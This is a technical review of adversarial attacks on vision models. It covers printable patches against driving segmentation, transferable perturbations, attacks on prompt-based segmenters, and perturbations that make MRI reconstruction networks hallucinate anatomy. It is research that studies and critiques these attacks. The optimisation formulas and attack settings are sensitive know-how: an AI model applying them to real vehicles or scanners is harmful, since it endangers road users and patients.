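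The figures reported under attack for EroSeg training are probably too high, because Song and colleagues tested their models only with 10 and 20 steps of plain PGD and a Carlini and Wagner attack designed for classifiers. The model that Gu and colleagues trained on three-step PGD had an mIoU of 17.3% after 20 attack steps, but only 4.0% after 100.

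## Do segmentation attacks work on real roads, unseen models and medical scans?

A printed patch beside a real road has damaged segmentation maps much less than perturbations added to digital images, and most of the damage was around the patch. Digital perturbations can transfer to an unseen model, most reliably when that model shares a feature extractor with the attacker's own. White-box attacks on medical photographs have made models output an outline taken from a different image.

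### How to optimise a patch for printing

Noise computed for one image stops working on a real road when the camera angle or lighting changes, as *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out. Researchers therefore use patches, visible patterns that an attacker could print on a poster or sign. A patch can have any colours, so the practical limit is its area.

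In 2022, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, optimised patches over random changes, much as Qin and colleagues optimised sounds over simulated rooms. If $p$ is the patch, the attacker solves

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,a,\,\eta}\Big[L\big(f(g(x,\, a(p),\, \eta)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a driving image, $a$ changes the patch's appearance, $\eta$ sets its position and size, and $g$ pastes the patch into the image. For Cityscapes street scenes, the patch's size varied from 80% to 120%, its position shifted by up to half its width and height, and it received random noise. Later tests also varied brightness and contrast. Two extra loss terms favour smooth patterns and colours that a printer can reproduce.

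The main loss excludes the pixels beneath the patch. It splits the rest into those the model labels correctly and those it labels wrongly, as SegPGD does, and scales the two groups' gradients to the same length. It then weights the correct group by its share of these pixels, so if 70% are still correct, they get 70% of the weight. On ICNet, a fast model designed for driving, this attack converged after about 25 passes through the training images. With the ordinary loss, the patch was still slowly improving after 200 passes, which took nearly six hours.

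### Damage beneath the patch and elsewhere

Any poster changes the labels beneath it by hiding what was there. The largest patch that Nesti and colleagues tested, 300 by 600 pixels, covers about 9% of a Cityscapes image. A random pattern of that size lowered ICNet's mIoU from 78% to 60%. A follow-up by Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, excluded the pixels beneath the patch from the score. The random pattern then lowered mIoU only to 75%, so most of the original drop came from the pixels it covered.

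Optimised patches also did a lot of damage elsewhere. The table gives mIoU outside the patch for three fast models.

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | Two optimised patches, same total area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 78% | 75% | 43% | 21% |
| BiSeNet | 69% | 65% | 22% | 20% |
| DDRNet | 78% | 76% | 53% | 35% |

Smaller patches were much weaker. With a patch covering about 2% of the image, mIoU was 62% on ICNet, 48% on BiSeNet and 70% on DDRNet.

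PSPNet, a slower model that combines features from the whole scene, did far worse. One large patch reduced its mIoU to 1%, a score that includes the pixels under the patch. PSPNet may be more vulnerable because it uses distant context, which gives a patch more influence over the rest of the map.

Hiding a chosen class was harder. Rossolini and colleagues computed pairs of patches for single images to make the models label pedestrians as whatever surrounded them. The IoU for pedestrians fell from 48% to 19% on ICNet, from 56% to 30% on BiSeNet and from 65% to 26% on DDRNet. A real poster would have to keep working as the car and the pedestrians moved. Rossolini and colleagues argue that an attack that only partly succeeds on single images could not do this.

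### From the simulator to the street

Nesti and colleagues next put their patches on billboards in CARLA, a driving simulator. They also computed a version for each location using the exact positions of the camera and billboard. Across three models and three locations, the best patch lowered mIoU by 2 to 13 points more than a random one, averaging about 6. On Cityscapes, patches with the same number of pixels had lowered it by 8 to 18 points more than random ones, averaging about 13. The effect in the simulator was therefore a little under half the effect on Cityscapes, though this is a rough estimate because the billboards appeared at different sizes and the models had been fine-tuned on simulated images.

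Patches optimised for one fixed position did the most damage on Cityscapes but almost none in CARLA, where they lowered the score by at most 2 points more than random patterns did. A strong result on digital images can therefore be a poor guide to how a printed patch will perform.

For the street test, Nesti and colleagues printed a patch optimised for ICNet as a 1 m by 2 m poster and filmed it from a car. The poster changed a significant area of the segmentation map, while a random one did not. Distant parts of the scene were unaffected, and the effect weakened with the poster's distance from the camera. They published example images but no mIoU for this test, so readers cannot calculate how much of the digital effect carried over to the road. They had trouble finding a quiet street where the model worked well, and large, high-quality prints were expensive.

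Other tests show that printed patches can work at close range. In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), a patch optimised in simulation made a model label a real cylinder as a cube. That experiment used simple shapes, and the segmentation of the real photographs was already noisy. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) uses a simulated driving scene to test patches disguised as manhole covers, which would attract less attention than a poster of coloured noise.

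### Attacking an unseen model

An untargeted attack on a classifier has to change one label, while an attack on a segmentation model has to change thousands of pixel labels. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give two further reasons in *SegTrans* why segmentation attacks transfer poorly between models. First, models use context, so if a perturbation disguises a motorcycle, the target model may still recognise it from the person riding it. Second, models rely on different parts of the same image, so a perturbation fitted to one model's features can miss those that another uses.

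Their attack, SegTrans, tries to weaken both effects by showing the source model only fragments of the image. It divides the image into 16 cells, keeps a random rectangle in each and blacks out the rest. Each round uses five such masks $m_j$ and maximises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5} L\big(f_{\text{source}}((x+\delta) \odot m_j),\, y\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each pixel by 0 or 1. The perturbation can't depend on the whole scene, because the source model never sees it.

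The table shows how many percentage points of mIoU the target model lost with a budget of 8/255. The backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, is in brackets. The older attacks include SegPGD, CosPGD and several designed for classifiers.

| Source model | Target model | Dataset | Target's clean mIoU | PGD | Best older attack | SegTrans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN (ResNet50) | DeepLabV3+ (ResNet101) | VOC | 75.6% | 37.9 | 51.1 | 62.6 |
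| PSPNet (ResNet50) | DeepLabV3+ (ResNet101) | Cityscapes | 64.1% | 38.5 | 51.5 | 54.4 |
| FCN (MobileNet) | PSPNet (ResNet50) | VOC | 71.5% | 23.7 | 38.7 | 43.1 |
| DeepLabV3+ (MobileNet) | PSPNet (ResNet50) | VOC | 71.5% | 15.0 | 30.0 | 31.3 |
| DeepLabV3+ (MobileNet) | PSPNet (ResNet50) | Cityscapes | 60.6% | 15.9 | 42.2 | 48.3 |

Song and colleagues say that SegTrans achieves a success rate of over 50% across 288 settings, where "success rate" means points of mIoU lost. But many of their results are below 50, and the lowest is 25.0.

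That lowest figure comes from an attack transferred between two versions of DeepLabV3+ with different backbones, MobileNet and ResNet101. By contrast, an attack computed on FCN lowered PSPNet's score of 71.5 by 69.9 points when both used ResNet50. A shared backbone therefore seems to matter more than a shared design. Many developers build on public backbones, so an attacker who guesses the right one may need to know little else about the model.

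The comparison with older attacks is somewhat biased in SegTrans's favour. All the attacks had the same L-infinity budget, but SegTrans used more of it. On VOC, its perturbations had a PSNR of about 30.5 dB, compared with 37.6 dB for PGD. That corresponds to a typical change per colour value of 7.5 brightness levels for SegTrans and 3.3 for PGD, out of a maximum of 8. Some of the extra damage may come from this larger perturbation rather than the fragments.

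### When the attacker doesn't know the prompt

Some newer models segment whatever the user asks for. With Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), the user clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and the model returns a mask. An attacker who alters the photograph in advance doesn't know where the user will click.

Attack-SAM (2023) tries to make the mask disappear. SAM gives positive scores to pixels inside the object and negative scores to the others, and the attack lowers every score above −10. A pixel with a score of 4 contributes $(4+10)^2 = 196$ to the loss, and one at −12 contributes nothing. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *MBA* that the attack often fails if the user clicks a point other than the one it was optimised for. SRA, a 2024 attack, optimises over a grid of points across the target region to work wherever in that region the user clicks.

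Text prompts vary much more than clicks. A user might call the same person "the man on the left", "the guy in red" or "the one holding a cup". Chen and colleagues found that the simplest approach, optimising the image against several phrases at once, makes the perturbation fit those phrases too closely.

Their attack, MBA, also changes the phrases while it runs. A gradient can't turn one word gradually into another, but it can adjust the phrase's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. If $e_k$ is the embedding of phrase $k$ and $M$ is an empty mask, the attack solves

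$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \max_{\|\tau_k\|_\infty \le 0.2}\; \sum_k L\big(f(x+\delta,\; e_k+\tau_k),\, M\big)$$

The attack optimizes the image perturbation $\delta$ to empty the mask. Every ten steps, $\tau_k$ moves the prompt embeddings in the direction that best restores the mask, so $\delta$ must work against harder prompts than the original ones. The attack never alters the user's real prompt.

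Chen and colleagues tested this on 750 images from each of three datasets, with white-box access and a budget of 16/255. They used one phrase per object to compute the attack and the remaining phrases to test it. They counted an attack as successful if the predicted mask had less than 30% as many pixels as the true one. The table shows success rates on RefCOCO, one of the three datasets. EVF-SAM and EVF-SAM2 are versions of SAM and SAM 2 that accept text, and DMMI is a separate model.

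| Attack | EVF-SAM | EVF-SAM2 | DMMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM | 5.4% | 0.8% | – |
| SRA | 6.0% | 0.7% | – |
| One phrase | 36.6% | 16.0% | 43.1% |
| Several phrases | 81.7% | 26.4% | 66.0% |
| MBA | 84.1% | 34.6% | 71.0% |

Most of the improvement came from using several phrases, and changing the embeddings added only 2 to 8 points. The test was also easier than one with a fully unknown prompt, because the attacker had already used one phrase for each object and the new phrases described the same objects in different words.

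The budget was 16/255, twice the usual 8/255, and the attack succeeded much less often at smaller budgets. In a test that appears to use DMMI and longer phrases, success fell from 63.5% at 16/255 to 30.6% at 8/255 and 10.8% at 4/255.

EVF-SAM2 resisted the attacks best. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its memory of earlier images and prompts, but that explanation is doubtful because the tests used separate photographs, with no earlier frames to store.

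### Medical images

Medical researchers usually measure segmentation with the Dice score. If $A$ is the set of pixels that the model marks and $B$ the set that an expert marks, then

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

Suppose an expert marks 100 pixels as a lesion, the model marks 80, and 60 are in both. The Dice score is 120/180, or 0.67, while the IoU is 60/120, or 0.5. For a single mask, each score determines the other: $\text{Dice} = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$.

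*Impact of Adversarial Examples on Deep Learning Models for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) attacked two U-Nets, a common type of medical segmentation network. One outlined the optic disc in photographs of the retina, and the other outlined skin lesions. The attacker's target mask was the outline from another image in the same dataset, so it had a plausible shape.

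Like Dense Adversary Generation, the attack computes its gradient only from pixels that don't yet have the desired label. Fewer of these pixels remain as the prediction approaches the target, so the attack takes larger steps. The table gives averages over 1,000 adversarial examples, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | IoU with target, all pixels used | IoU with target, full attack | L2 norm | L-infinity norm |
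|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optic disc | 47% | 97% | 2.47 | 0.17 |
| Skin lesion | 43% | 89% | 3.88 | 0.16 |

For a single image, an IoU of 97% corresponds to a Dice score of 0.98, and an IoU of 89% to 0.94. These figures measure agreement with the attacker's mask. Ozbulak and colleagues don't report Dice scores against the true outline before and after the attack, so their results don't show how much accuracy the models lost.

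The attack was designed to keep the L2 norm of the changes small, but it set no fixed limit on their size. Ozbulak and colleagues describe the changes as mostly invisible, but on the retina images the largest change to a single value averaged about 43 of 255 brightness levels, more than five times the usual limit of 8. A strict L-infinity budget might therefore have made the attack less successful.

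A targeted attack could look harmless even with Dice scores from before and after the attack. If an attacker removes 20 pixels from a 100-pixel lesion in the segmentation map, the Dice score is still 0.89, although the lesion appears a fifth smaller. A doctor who uses its size to judge whether a treatment is working could draw the wrong conclusion.

*Intelligent image synthesis to attack a segmentation CNN using adversarial learning* (2019) deforms the anatomy in an image and changes its appearance to lower a model's Dice score by an amount the attacker chooses. The attacker cannot choose the outline the model produces. Because the anatomy changes, this is closer to a test of how a model handles unusual patients than to a hidden change in one patient's image.

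## Can a tiny change in scanner data put a false detail into an image?

A tiny change in scanner data can put a false detail into an image, at least in digital tests where the attacker knows the reconstruction network. Changes weaker than a scanner's own noise have made networks distort anatomy and produce structures that aren't in the body. This is partly because a fast scan leaves so much unmeasured that two different images can give almost the same data. There is less evidence that an attacker can choose the detail and where it appears, and most of it comes from one 2026 paper.

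### What a fast scan leaves out

If $x$ is the true image and $y$ the scanner's measurements, then

$$y = Ax + e$$

where the matrix $A$ is the forward model and $e$ is noise. Reconstruction is the inverse problem of recovering $x$ from $y$.

In MRI, $A$ is a Fourier transform, which describes the image as a sum of waves. Each measurement gives the strength and position of one wave, and the grid of these values is called k-space. Values near its centre describe broad shapes, and those further out describe edges and fine detail. In CT, $A$ is the Radon transform, which adds up the absorption along each X-ray line.

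An inverse Fourier transform turns complete k-space data directly into an image, but scanners often skip part of k-space to save time. Researchers imitate this by discarding part of the data from complete scans, such as those in NYU Langone Health's *fastMRI Dataset*, which includes raw data from 1,398 knee scans and 6,970 brain scans. For example, *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) keeps a quarter of the k-space columns and uses the image from the complete data as the correct answer.

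Because the scanner skips some measurements, many different images fit the same data. In an MRI example from *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020), the image has 65,536 unknown values and can be changed in 49,152 independent ways without changing any measurement. Together, these changes form the kernel of $A$.

For example, if an image has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, a measurement of 10 could come from (5, 5) or (9, 1). Raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the sum, so that change is in the kernel.

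### How reconstructors fill the gaps

The simplest method, zero-filling, sets every unmeasured k-space value to zero and applies the inverse transform. The result is usually blurred or has faint repeated copies of the anatomy. Classical methods do better by combining the data with a general assumption about images:

$$\min_x \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|y - Ax\|_2^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

The first term keeps the image consistent with the measurements, and the regulariser $R$ penalises unlikely images. A common regulariser is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In the two-pixel example it is 0 for (5, 5) and 8 for (9, 1), so the method returns (5, 5).

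A learned reconstructor replaces this general assumption with patterns from past scans. If (9, 1) is typical at that place in a knee, the network can learn to return it. Some methods use a network to clean up a zero-filled image in one pass. Others alternate between learned corrections and steps that make the image fit the measurements better, or use a network as the regulariser $R$.

All of these designs base part of the image on other patients' scans. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a 2025 clinical review, warns that the risk of hallucination rises as scans become faster and measure less.

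### Why accuracy can force instability

Suppose a reconstructor $f$ recovers two images, $x$ and $x'$, each to within an error of $r$. Their measurements differ by only a small amount, $d = \|Ax - Ax'\|$. The distance between the images can't exceed the length of a route that passes through both reconstructions:

$$\|x - x'\| \le \|x - f(Ax)\| + \|f(Ax) - f(Ax')\| + \|f(Ax') - x'\|$$

The first and last terms are at most $r$, so the two outputs must differ by at least $\|x-x'\| - 2r$. Dividing by the change in the measurements gives

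$$\frac{\|f(Ax) - f(Ax')\|}{\|Ax - Ax'\|} \;\ge\; \frac{\|x - x'\| - 2r}{d}$$

If the images are a distance of 1 apart, with $r = 0.1$ and $d = 0.01$, the reconstructor magnifies some change in its input by a factor of at least 80.

This is the basic instability result in Gottschling and colleagues' theory. In one of their examples, adding a tumour changes the image by 0.4 but the measurements by only 0.005566. A reconstructor that recovered both images perfectly would therefore have to magnify the difference in measurements about 72 times.

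The same argument explains both false positives and false negatives. Let $x$ be a healthy scan and $x'$ the same scan with a tumour. If an error of size $d$ turns the healthy patient's measurements into $Ax'$, the reconstructor shows a tumour. The opposite error hides a real tumour. Checking the output against the measurements doesn't solve the problem, because both images fit either set of measurements to within $d$.

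The derivation also holds for methods that aren't neural networks. A method that never shows the tumour can be perfectly stable, but it misses every tumour of that kind. If $d$ is smaller than the usual noise, no method can reliably tell the two images apart from the measurements alone.

If the tumour lies entirely in the kernel, $d$ is 0 and both patients give identical measurements. The reconstructor must return the same image for both, so for at least one patient its error is at least half the distance between the two true images. If it learned to recover the image with the tumour, it would also add the tumour to the healthy patient's image. The peer-reviewed version of *The Troublesome Kernel* describes this as wrongly transferring details from one image to another, and finds that standard training may encourage such errors.

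### The 2020 experiments

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks, four for MRI and two for CT. They searched for a small change $r$ to the image that maximized $\|f(y + Ar) - f(y)\|$, where $f$ is the network, $y$ is the scanner data and $A$ converts an image to scanner data. For one network, AUTOMAP, they added the change directly to the scanner data instead.

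They also added small, clearly visible details, such as playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", and checked whether the networks reproduced them. This second test used no adversarial perturbation. A network that failed it would probably lose other details of the same size. In a third test, they gave the networks more or fewer measurements than in training. A dash in the table means the main article reports no result.

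| Network | Scan | Tiny perturbations | Small added details | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | MRI, 60% measured | Severe distortion | Kept | Network can't accept them |
| DAGAN | MRI, 20% | – | Badly blurred | Quality fell |
| Deep MRI | MRI, 33% | Severe distortion | Kept | Quality rose |
| MRI-VN | MRI, 15% | Misleading artefacts | Partly lost | Quality levelled off |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 lines | Moderate instability, with severe artefacts | – | Quality fell |
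| Ell 50 | CT, 50 lines | – | All lost | Quality fell most |

Deep MRI reproduced added details very well but was highly unstable under tiny perturbations. The derivation above suggests why a network can have both properties, since one that responds to small details must also respond to small changes in the data. Ell 50's failure is less surprising because its training images contained only ellipses.

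A smaller perturbation could be more dangerous than a larger one. The smallest perturbation against Deep MRI was invisible but produced an artefact that could pass for anatomy, whereas the largest produced an image that a doctor would reject as broken. On AUTOMAP, stronger perturbations gradually erased a small heart shape that the researchers had added to a brain image. The output looked noisy, which is common in MRI, so a doctor might not suspect that a detail was missing.

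Extra measurements made images worse with DAGAN and both CT networks, a problem that can arise without an attacker. Some scanners let staff change the amount of data collected for each scan, and staff would expect more data to give a better image. The images probably got worse because the networks had learned to remove the artefacts of one sampling pattern, and a different pattern produces different artefacts. Antun and colleagues conclude that developers may need to retrain a network for every pattern and sampling rate.

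The same perturbations did not affect classical methods, but Antun and colleagues had designed them to disrupt the networks. The published examples show severe failures in quite different network designs, but not how often such failures occur. Antun and colleagues say that instability alone should not rule out learned reconstruction, because large tests might show that harmful artefacts are rare.

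### Drawing a false line

The 2020 perturbations made the output as wrong as possible, without choosing the error. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, tried to add a specific detail. They first ran the network on an unaltered scan and drew a short white line at the centre of its output. This became the target image $y_t$. A mask $m$ marks the line's pixels with 1 and all others with 0. For raw data $z$, the attack then solves

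$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \frac{\|m \odot (f(z+\delta) - y_t)\|_2^2}{\|m\|_1} + \frac{\|(1-m) \odot (f(z+\delta) - f(z))\|_2^2}{\|1-m\|_1}$$

The first term rewards the network for producing the line, and the second for leaving the rest of the image unchanged. Each term is averaged over its own region because a line of 3 by 40 pixels covers only 0.1% of a 320 by 320 image and would hardly affect an average over all pixels. Metzen and colleagues had this problem when they tried to hide pedestrians.

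The attack needs only the network and the raw data, not the fully sampled image. It takes 150 projected gradient steps and keeps the best perturbation found. It changes only the real part of each complex k-space value, by at most 10⁻⁶ in the data's units.

Buğday and colleagues attacked two networks that other researchers had trained on fastMRI. The first, UNet, cleans up a zero-filled image, and the second, E2E-VarNet, alternates learned corrections with steps that use the measurements. Most of the scans were multi-coil, meaning several receiver coils recorded the signal at once.

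The first results column compares zero-filled images made from the original and altered data. The other columns compare the network's reconstructions of the same two sets of data. All figures are averages.

| Network | Scan | PSNR, zero-filled images | PSNR, reconstructions | NRMSE, reconstructions | SSIM, reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | Knee, single-coil | 55.6 dB | 34.2 dB | 0.17 | 0.95 |
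| UNet | Knee, multi-coil | 50.4 dB | 28.5 dB | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| UNet | Brain, multi-coil | 61.7 dB | 26.0 dB | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| E2E-VarNet | Knee, multi-coil | 50.7 dB | 31.7 dB | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| E2E-VarNet | Brain, multi-coil | 60.1 dB | 41.7 dB | 0.10 | 0.98 |

The zero-filled images were almost identical, with an SSIM of 1.00 and an NRMSE of 0.01 or 0.02. Their PSNR of 50 to 62 dB corresponds to a typical change of 0.3% to 0.08% of the maximum brightness. The networks magnified these changes. On brain scans, the typical error grew about 60-fold with UNet and about 8-fold with E2E-VarNet, judging by the average PSNR.

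Which network did worse on multi-coil knee scans depends on the metric. E2E-VarNet did better on PSNR and SSIM, but UNet did better on NRMSE. The results also varied a great deal from scan to scan. UNet's NRMSE on brain scans averaged 0.76 with a standard deviation of 1.07, so a minority of very bad reconstructions may account for much of that average.

### Did the line appear?

The table shows that the reconstructions changed, but not that they contained the chosen line. Buğday and colleagues report no success rate. They treat the attack as successful because the final loss was almost always around 10⁻⁸ or lower, which they call negligibly small.

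That number is hard to interpret without the scale of the images, because fastMRI's raw values are also tiny. *Inference Stage Denoising for Undersampled MRI Reconstruction* (2024) gives the noise in single-coil knee scans as about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The loss is a squared error, so a loss of 10⁻⁸ means a typical error of 10⁻⁴, about nine times the noise.

We can estimate the maximum brightness from the table. If the Fourier transform preserves total energy, as it usually does, a perturbation of at most 10⁻⁶ per k-space value changes a typical pixel by at most about 10⁻⁶. A PSNR of 55.6 dB then implies a maximum brightness of roughly 6 × 10⁻⁴, so an error of 10⁻⁴ is about a sixth of the full range. If the tissue at the centre already had 80% of the maximum brightness and the target line had 100%, an image with no line would have a loss of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸.

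The table also gives a reason to distrust the loss. The loss's second term is supposed to keep the rest of the image unchanged, yet UNet's brain reconstructions had an average NRMSE of 0.76, which is too large for a thin line to explain. Evidently the loss can look negligible even when the rest of the image has changed severely.

Buğday and colleagues judged the images themselves and marked the areas they believed were hallucinated. In their examples, the distortion often spread far beyond the line. Brain images showed what looked like extra folds, and the shape of the knee joint changed, especially in multi-coil scans. The researchers call these changes biologically plausible and potentially misleading to experts, but no radiologist assessed them. The researchers had also selected these examples as successful.

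The printed pseudocode also limits the real part of every altered k-space value to between 0 and 1, which would erase all the negative values and change the scan far more than the budget allows. This may be an error in the printed version, because the zero-filled images are too similar for the scored data to have included that step.

The attack clearly destabilised both networks, but the evidence that it could control the added detail is much weaker. Measuring how often the line's brightness stood out from its surroundings would have been a simple test of that control. Buğday and colleagues suggest copying a real injury, such as a torn meniscus, into an image of a healthy knee, but they did not try it.

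### Could ordinary noise do the same?

Buğday and colleagues conclude that noise alone can easily cause hallucinations. The small size of their perturbation seems to support this. *Robust multi-coil MRI reconstruction via self-supervised denoising* (2024) reports average SNRs of 32 dB for fastMRI brain scans and 24 dB for knee scans, or noise of about 2.5% and 6% of a near-maximum brightness. The attack's changes were some 20 to 30 times smaller than this noise.

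But unlike random noise, an attack coordinates its changes. In a single-coil knee scan with 25,600 measured values (a quarter of a 320 by 320 grid), an attack that changes each value by 10⁻⁶ produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Random noise of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per value has a much larger norm, but its component in the attack's direction is typically only 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. To match the attack by chance, that component would have to be about 15 standard deviations from its average, which in practice never happens.

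This calculation doesn't give the overall risk, because many other perturbations could also be harmful. Antun and colleagues came closer to testing that risk when they took their smallest attack on Deep MRI and added random noise a quarter as large as the perturbation, and the artefact remained. Harmful inputs therefore seem to fill a region around the worst case and so have a probability above zero. *The Troublesome Kernel* says that hallucinations are "not rare events" in this sense, and the probability could still be extremely small.

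Patient movement and faulty equipment differ from random noise because they change many measurements in a coordinated way. Antun and colleagues mention both as possible causes and say estimating the combined probability may be very difficult. Buğday and colleagues report no test with random noise, so their results can't settle the question.

### Why the usual scores missed the false detail

A hospital that runs a fast scan has no complete scan to compare it with, so Buğday and colleagues tested whether a total variation reconstruction could serve as the reference. For each clean and altered scan, they measured how much the network's image differed from the total variation image. The scores for clean and altered scans overlapped almost completely, although the difference should have grown if the attack had added false details only to the network's image. SSIM scores for UNet's brain images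 showed an unusual peak near 10%, but still overlapped too much to be reliable.

One reason is that these scores average over all pixels, which is also why a missing lesion may barely change them. Suppose the false line covers 120 of 102,400 pixels, and each of those 120 is wrong by half the brightness range. The line adds 0.0003 to the mean squared error. If the two methods typically differ by 3% at every pixel on a clean scan, the error is already 0.0009, and the line lowers PSNR only from 30.5 to 29.2 dB. PSNR can easily vary more than that between patients. PSNR and SSIM also depend on which brightness counts as the maximum. *On learning adaptive acquisition policies for undersampled multi-coil MRI reconstruction* (2022) used the brightest value in each slice during training but the brightest in the whole scan for its published scores. Doubling that maximum raises PSNR by 6 dB without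 changing the image.

Averaging can't fully explain this result, because many of these attacks changed far more than a line. A change as large as the one in UNet's brain images should have stood out if the two methods had agreed closely on clean scans. They probably disagreed substantially even without an attack, perhaps in overall brightness or texture, which made total variation a poor reference for detecting attacks. The result rules out a simple threshold on these scores, but not a detector that compares small regions or first corrects for the usual differences between the methods.

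Buğday and colleagues chose not to train a neural network to detect altered scans because they expected that an attacker could add the detector's output to the attack's loss and learn to evade it, as has happened with many detectors for image classifiers.

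## Are learned reconstructors less stable than classical ones?

Learned reconstructors are not always less stable than classical ones. When researchers computed a separate attack for each method, classical methods failed too, and some networks trained with added noise had smaller errors under attack than total variation did. But individual networks can be very unstable, and ordinary trained networks lack the guarantees that classical methods have under certain conditions. It is still unclear which kind of method is more likely to add a small false detail or lose a real one, because most comparisons measure the average error over the whole image.

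### What classical methods guarantee

The case for classical methods rests on compressed sensing, the theory of recovering an image from few measurements when the image is sparse, meaning that a few numbers describe most of it. Most medical images are roughly sparse once a program converts them to wavelets, which record changes in brightness at different scales and positions. If the image is sparse enough and the sampling pattern is suitable, a classical method $f$ satisfies

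$$\|x - f(Ax + e)\|_2 \le C\,\|e\|_2$$

for some constant $C$. If $C$ is 5, a measurement error of 0.01 can cause an image error of at most 0.05.

The guarantee holds only if no two very different sparse images give almost the same measurements, so it may not cover a tumour that barely changes the measurements.

### Stable networks that no training can find

A large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function, including a stable reconstruction. But Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) proved in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* that no training algorithm can always find such a network. For any whole number $K$ above 2, they constructed a class of problems in which a network accurate to $K$ digits exists but no algorithm can reliably compute it. If $K$ is 3, for example, no algorithm can reliably achieve three correct digits, two digits can require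 an unlimited amount of training data, and one digit requires only a fixed amount.

The networks in this theorem have to reproduce the solutions of sparse optimisation problems, which can jump when the problem changes very slightly. Suppose we minimise $|x_1| + |x_2|$ subject to $a x_1 + b x_2 = 1$, where $a$ and $b$ are both close to 1. If $a$ is slightly larger, the solution is close to (1, 0), and if $b$ is slightly larger, it is close to (0, 1). A program that reads ten decimal places of $a$ and $b$ can't determine which solution is correct if they first differ in the eleventh. However many digits the program reads before it stops, some pairs will differ only in later ones.

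In this result, the solutions that no algorithm can compute are those of the classical methods themselves, so it doesn't show that networks are less stable than classical methods. If a classical solver could compute those solutions to $K$ digits for a finite set of measurements, a program could build a network that stored the answers, which would contradict the theorem.

The errors in question can also be too small to see in a scan. In a small test with 20 unknowns and 19 measurements, Colbrook and colleagues trained networks on 8,000 examples. For the class with $K = 6$, the error was 0.000003, which is slightly too large for accuracy to the sixth digit.

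Colbrook and colleagues also constructed stable networks, called FIRENETs. An algorithm builds them from the forward model and a description of how sparse the images are, without past scans. Their layers imitate the steps of a classical sparse solver. If $\delta$ covers both the measurement error and the image's departure from sparsity, the error of a FIRENET is at most a constant times

$$\delta + e^{-n}$$

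where the number of layers grows in proportion to $n$. At $n = 10$, the second term is already below 0.00005.

In tests, FIRENETs remained stable under perturbations at least as large as those that severely distorted AUTOMAP's images in the 2020 experiments. Colbrook and colleagues also tuned the attack on FIRENETs much more carefully. FIRENETs show that a neural network can be stable, but they are closer to a classical method than to a network that learns from other patients' scans.

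### Attacking total variation as well

Antun and colleagues had computed perturbations for networks and found that the same perturbations did little to classical methods. Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, computed perturbations for total variation too. For each method $f$, they solved

$$\max_{e}\; \|f(Ax+e) - x\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|e\|_2 \le \eta$$

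using projected gradient descent from several random starting points and keeping the worst result.

Total variation has no trained layers, but an iterative algorithm computes its image. Genzel and colleagues treated each iteration as a layer and computed gradients through them. The full calculation needed too much memory, so they used fewer iterations and started close to the solution. This shortcut may have weakened the attack and made total variation look more robust than it is.

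They trained more than 25 networks, adding random noise to the training measurements. The table compares total variation with two of the networks, UNet and ItNet. Like E2E-VarNet, ItNet alternates learned corrections with steps that use the measurements. The budget is the L2 norm of the perturbation relative to that of the measurements, and the results give the L2 norm of the error relative to that of the true image. The figures are averages over 50 test examples, or 30 for the knee images.

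| Data | Attack budget | Total variation | UNet | ItNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial one-dimensional signals | None | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| | 6% | 17.2% | 18.3% | 16.4% |
| Handwritten digits | None | 15.3% | 9.8% | 2.5% |
| | 10% | 50.9% | 25.1% | 18.1% |
| Artificial ellipse images, simulated MRI | None | 0.4% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| | 8% | 20.7% | 20.4% | 19.0% |
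| fastMRI knees | None | 8.4% | 8.2% | 7.1% |
| | 2.5% | 13.0% | 9.8% | 9.2% |

Total variation had the lowest error only with little or no noise, and only on the signals and ellipses, which suit its assumptions because they are mostly flat or smooth. On real knee scans, the attack raised total variation's error by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for UNet and 2.1 for ItNet. Genzel and colleagues had also adjusted total variation's settings to the amount of noise, which gave it an advantage.

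Worst-case noise was much more harmful than random noise for every method. Genzel and colleagues describe this gap as similar for classical and learned methods, but that depends on whether one measures the absolute or relative increase in error. On the ellipses, random noise at 8% gave an error of 5.5% for total variation and 2.5% for ItNet. The attack added about 15 percentage points to total variation's error and 16 to ItNet's, but it multiplied total variation's error by less than four and ItNet's by almost eight. Good results under random noise are thus a particularly poor guide to a network's worst-case error.

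Total variation and the networks also produced different kinds of errors. Total variation blurred fine details in the knee images until they resembled an oil painting. The networks' images stayed sharp, and the centre of the knee was largely unaffected, but the fat around it showed small vessel-like structures. These structures appeared only with large perturbations, when total variation's images were already badly distorted.

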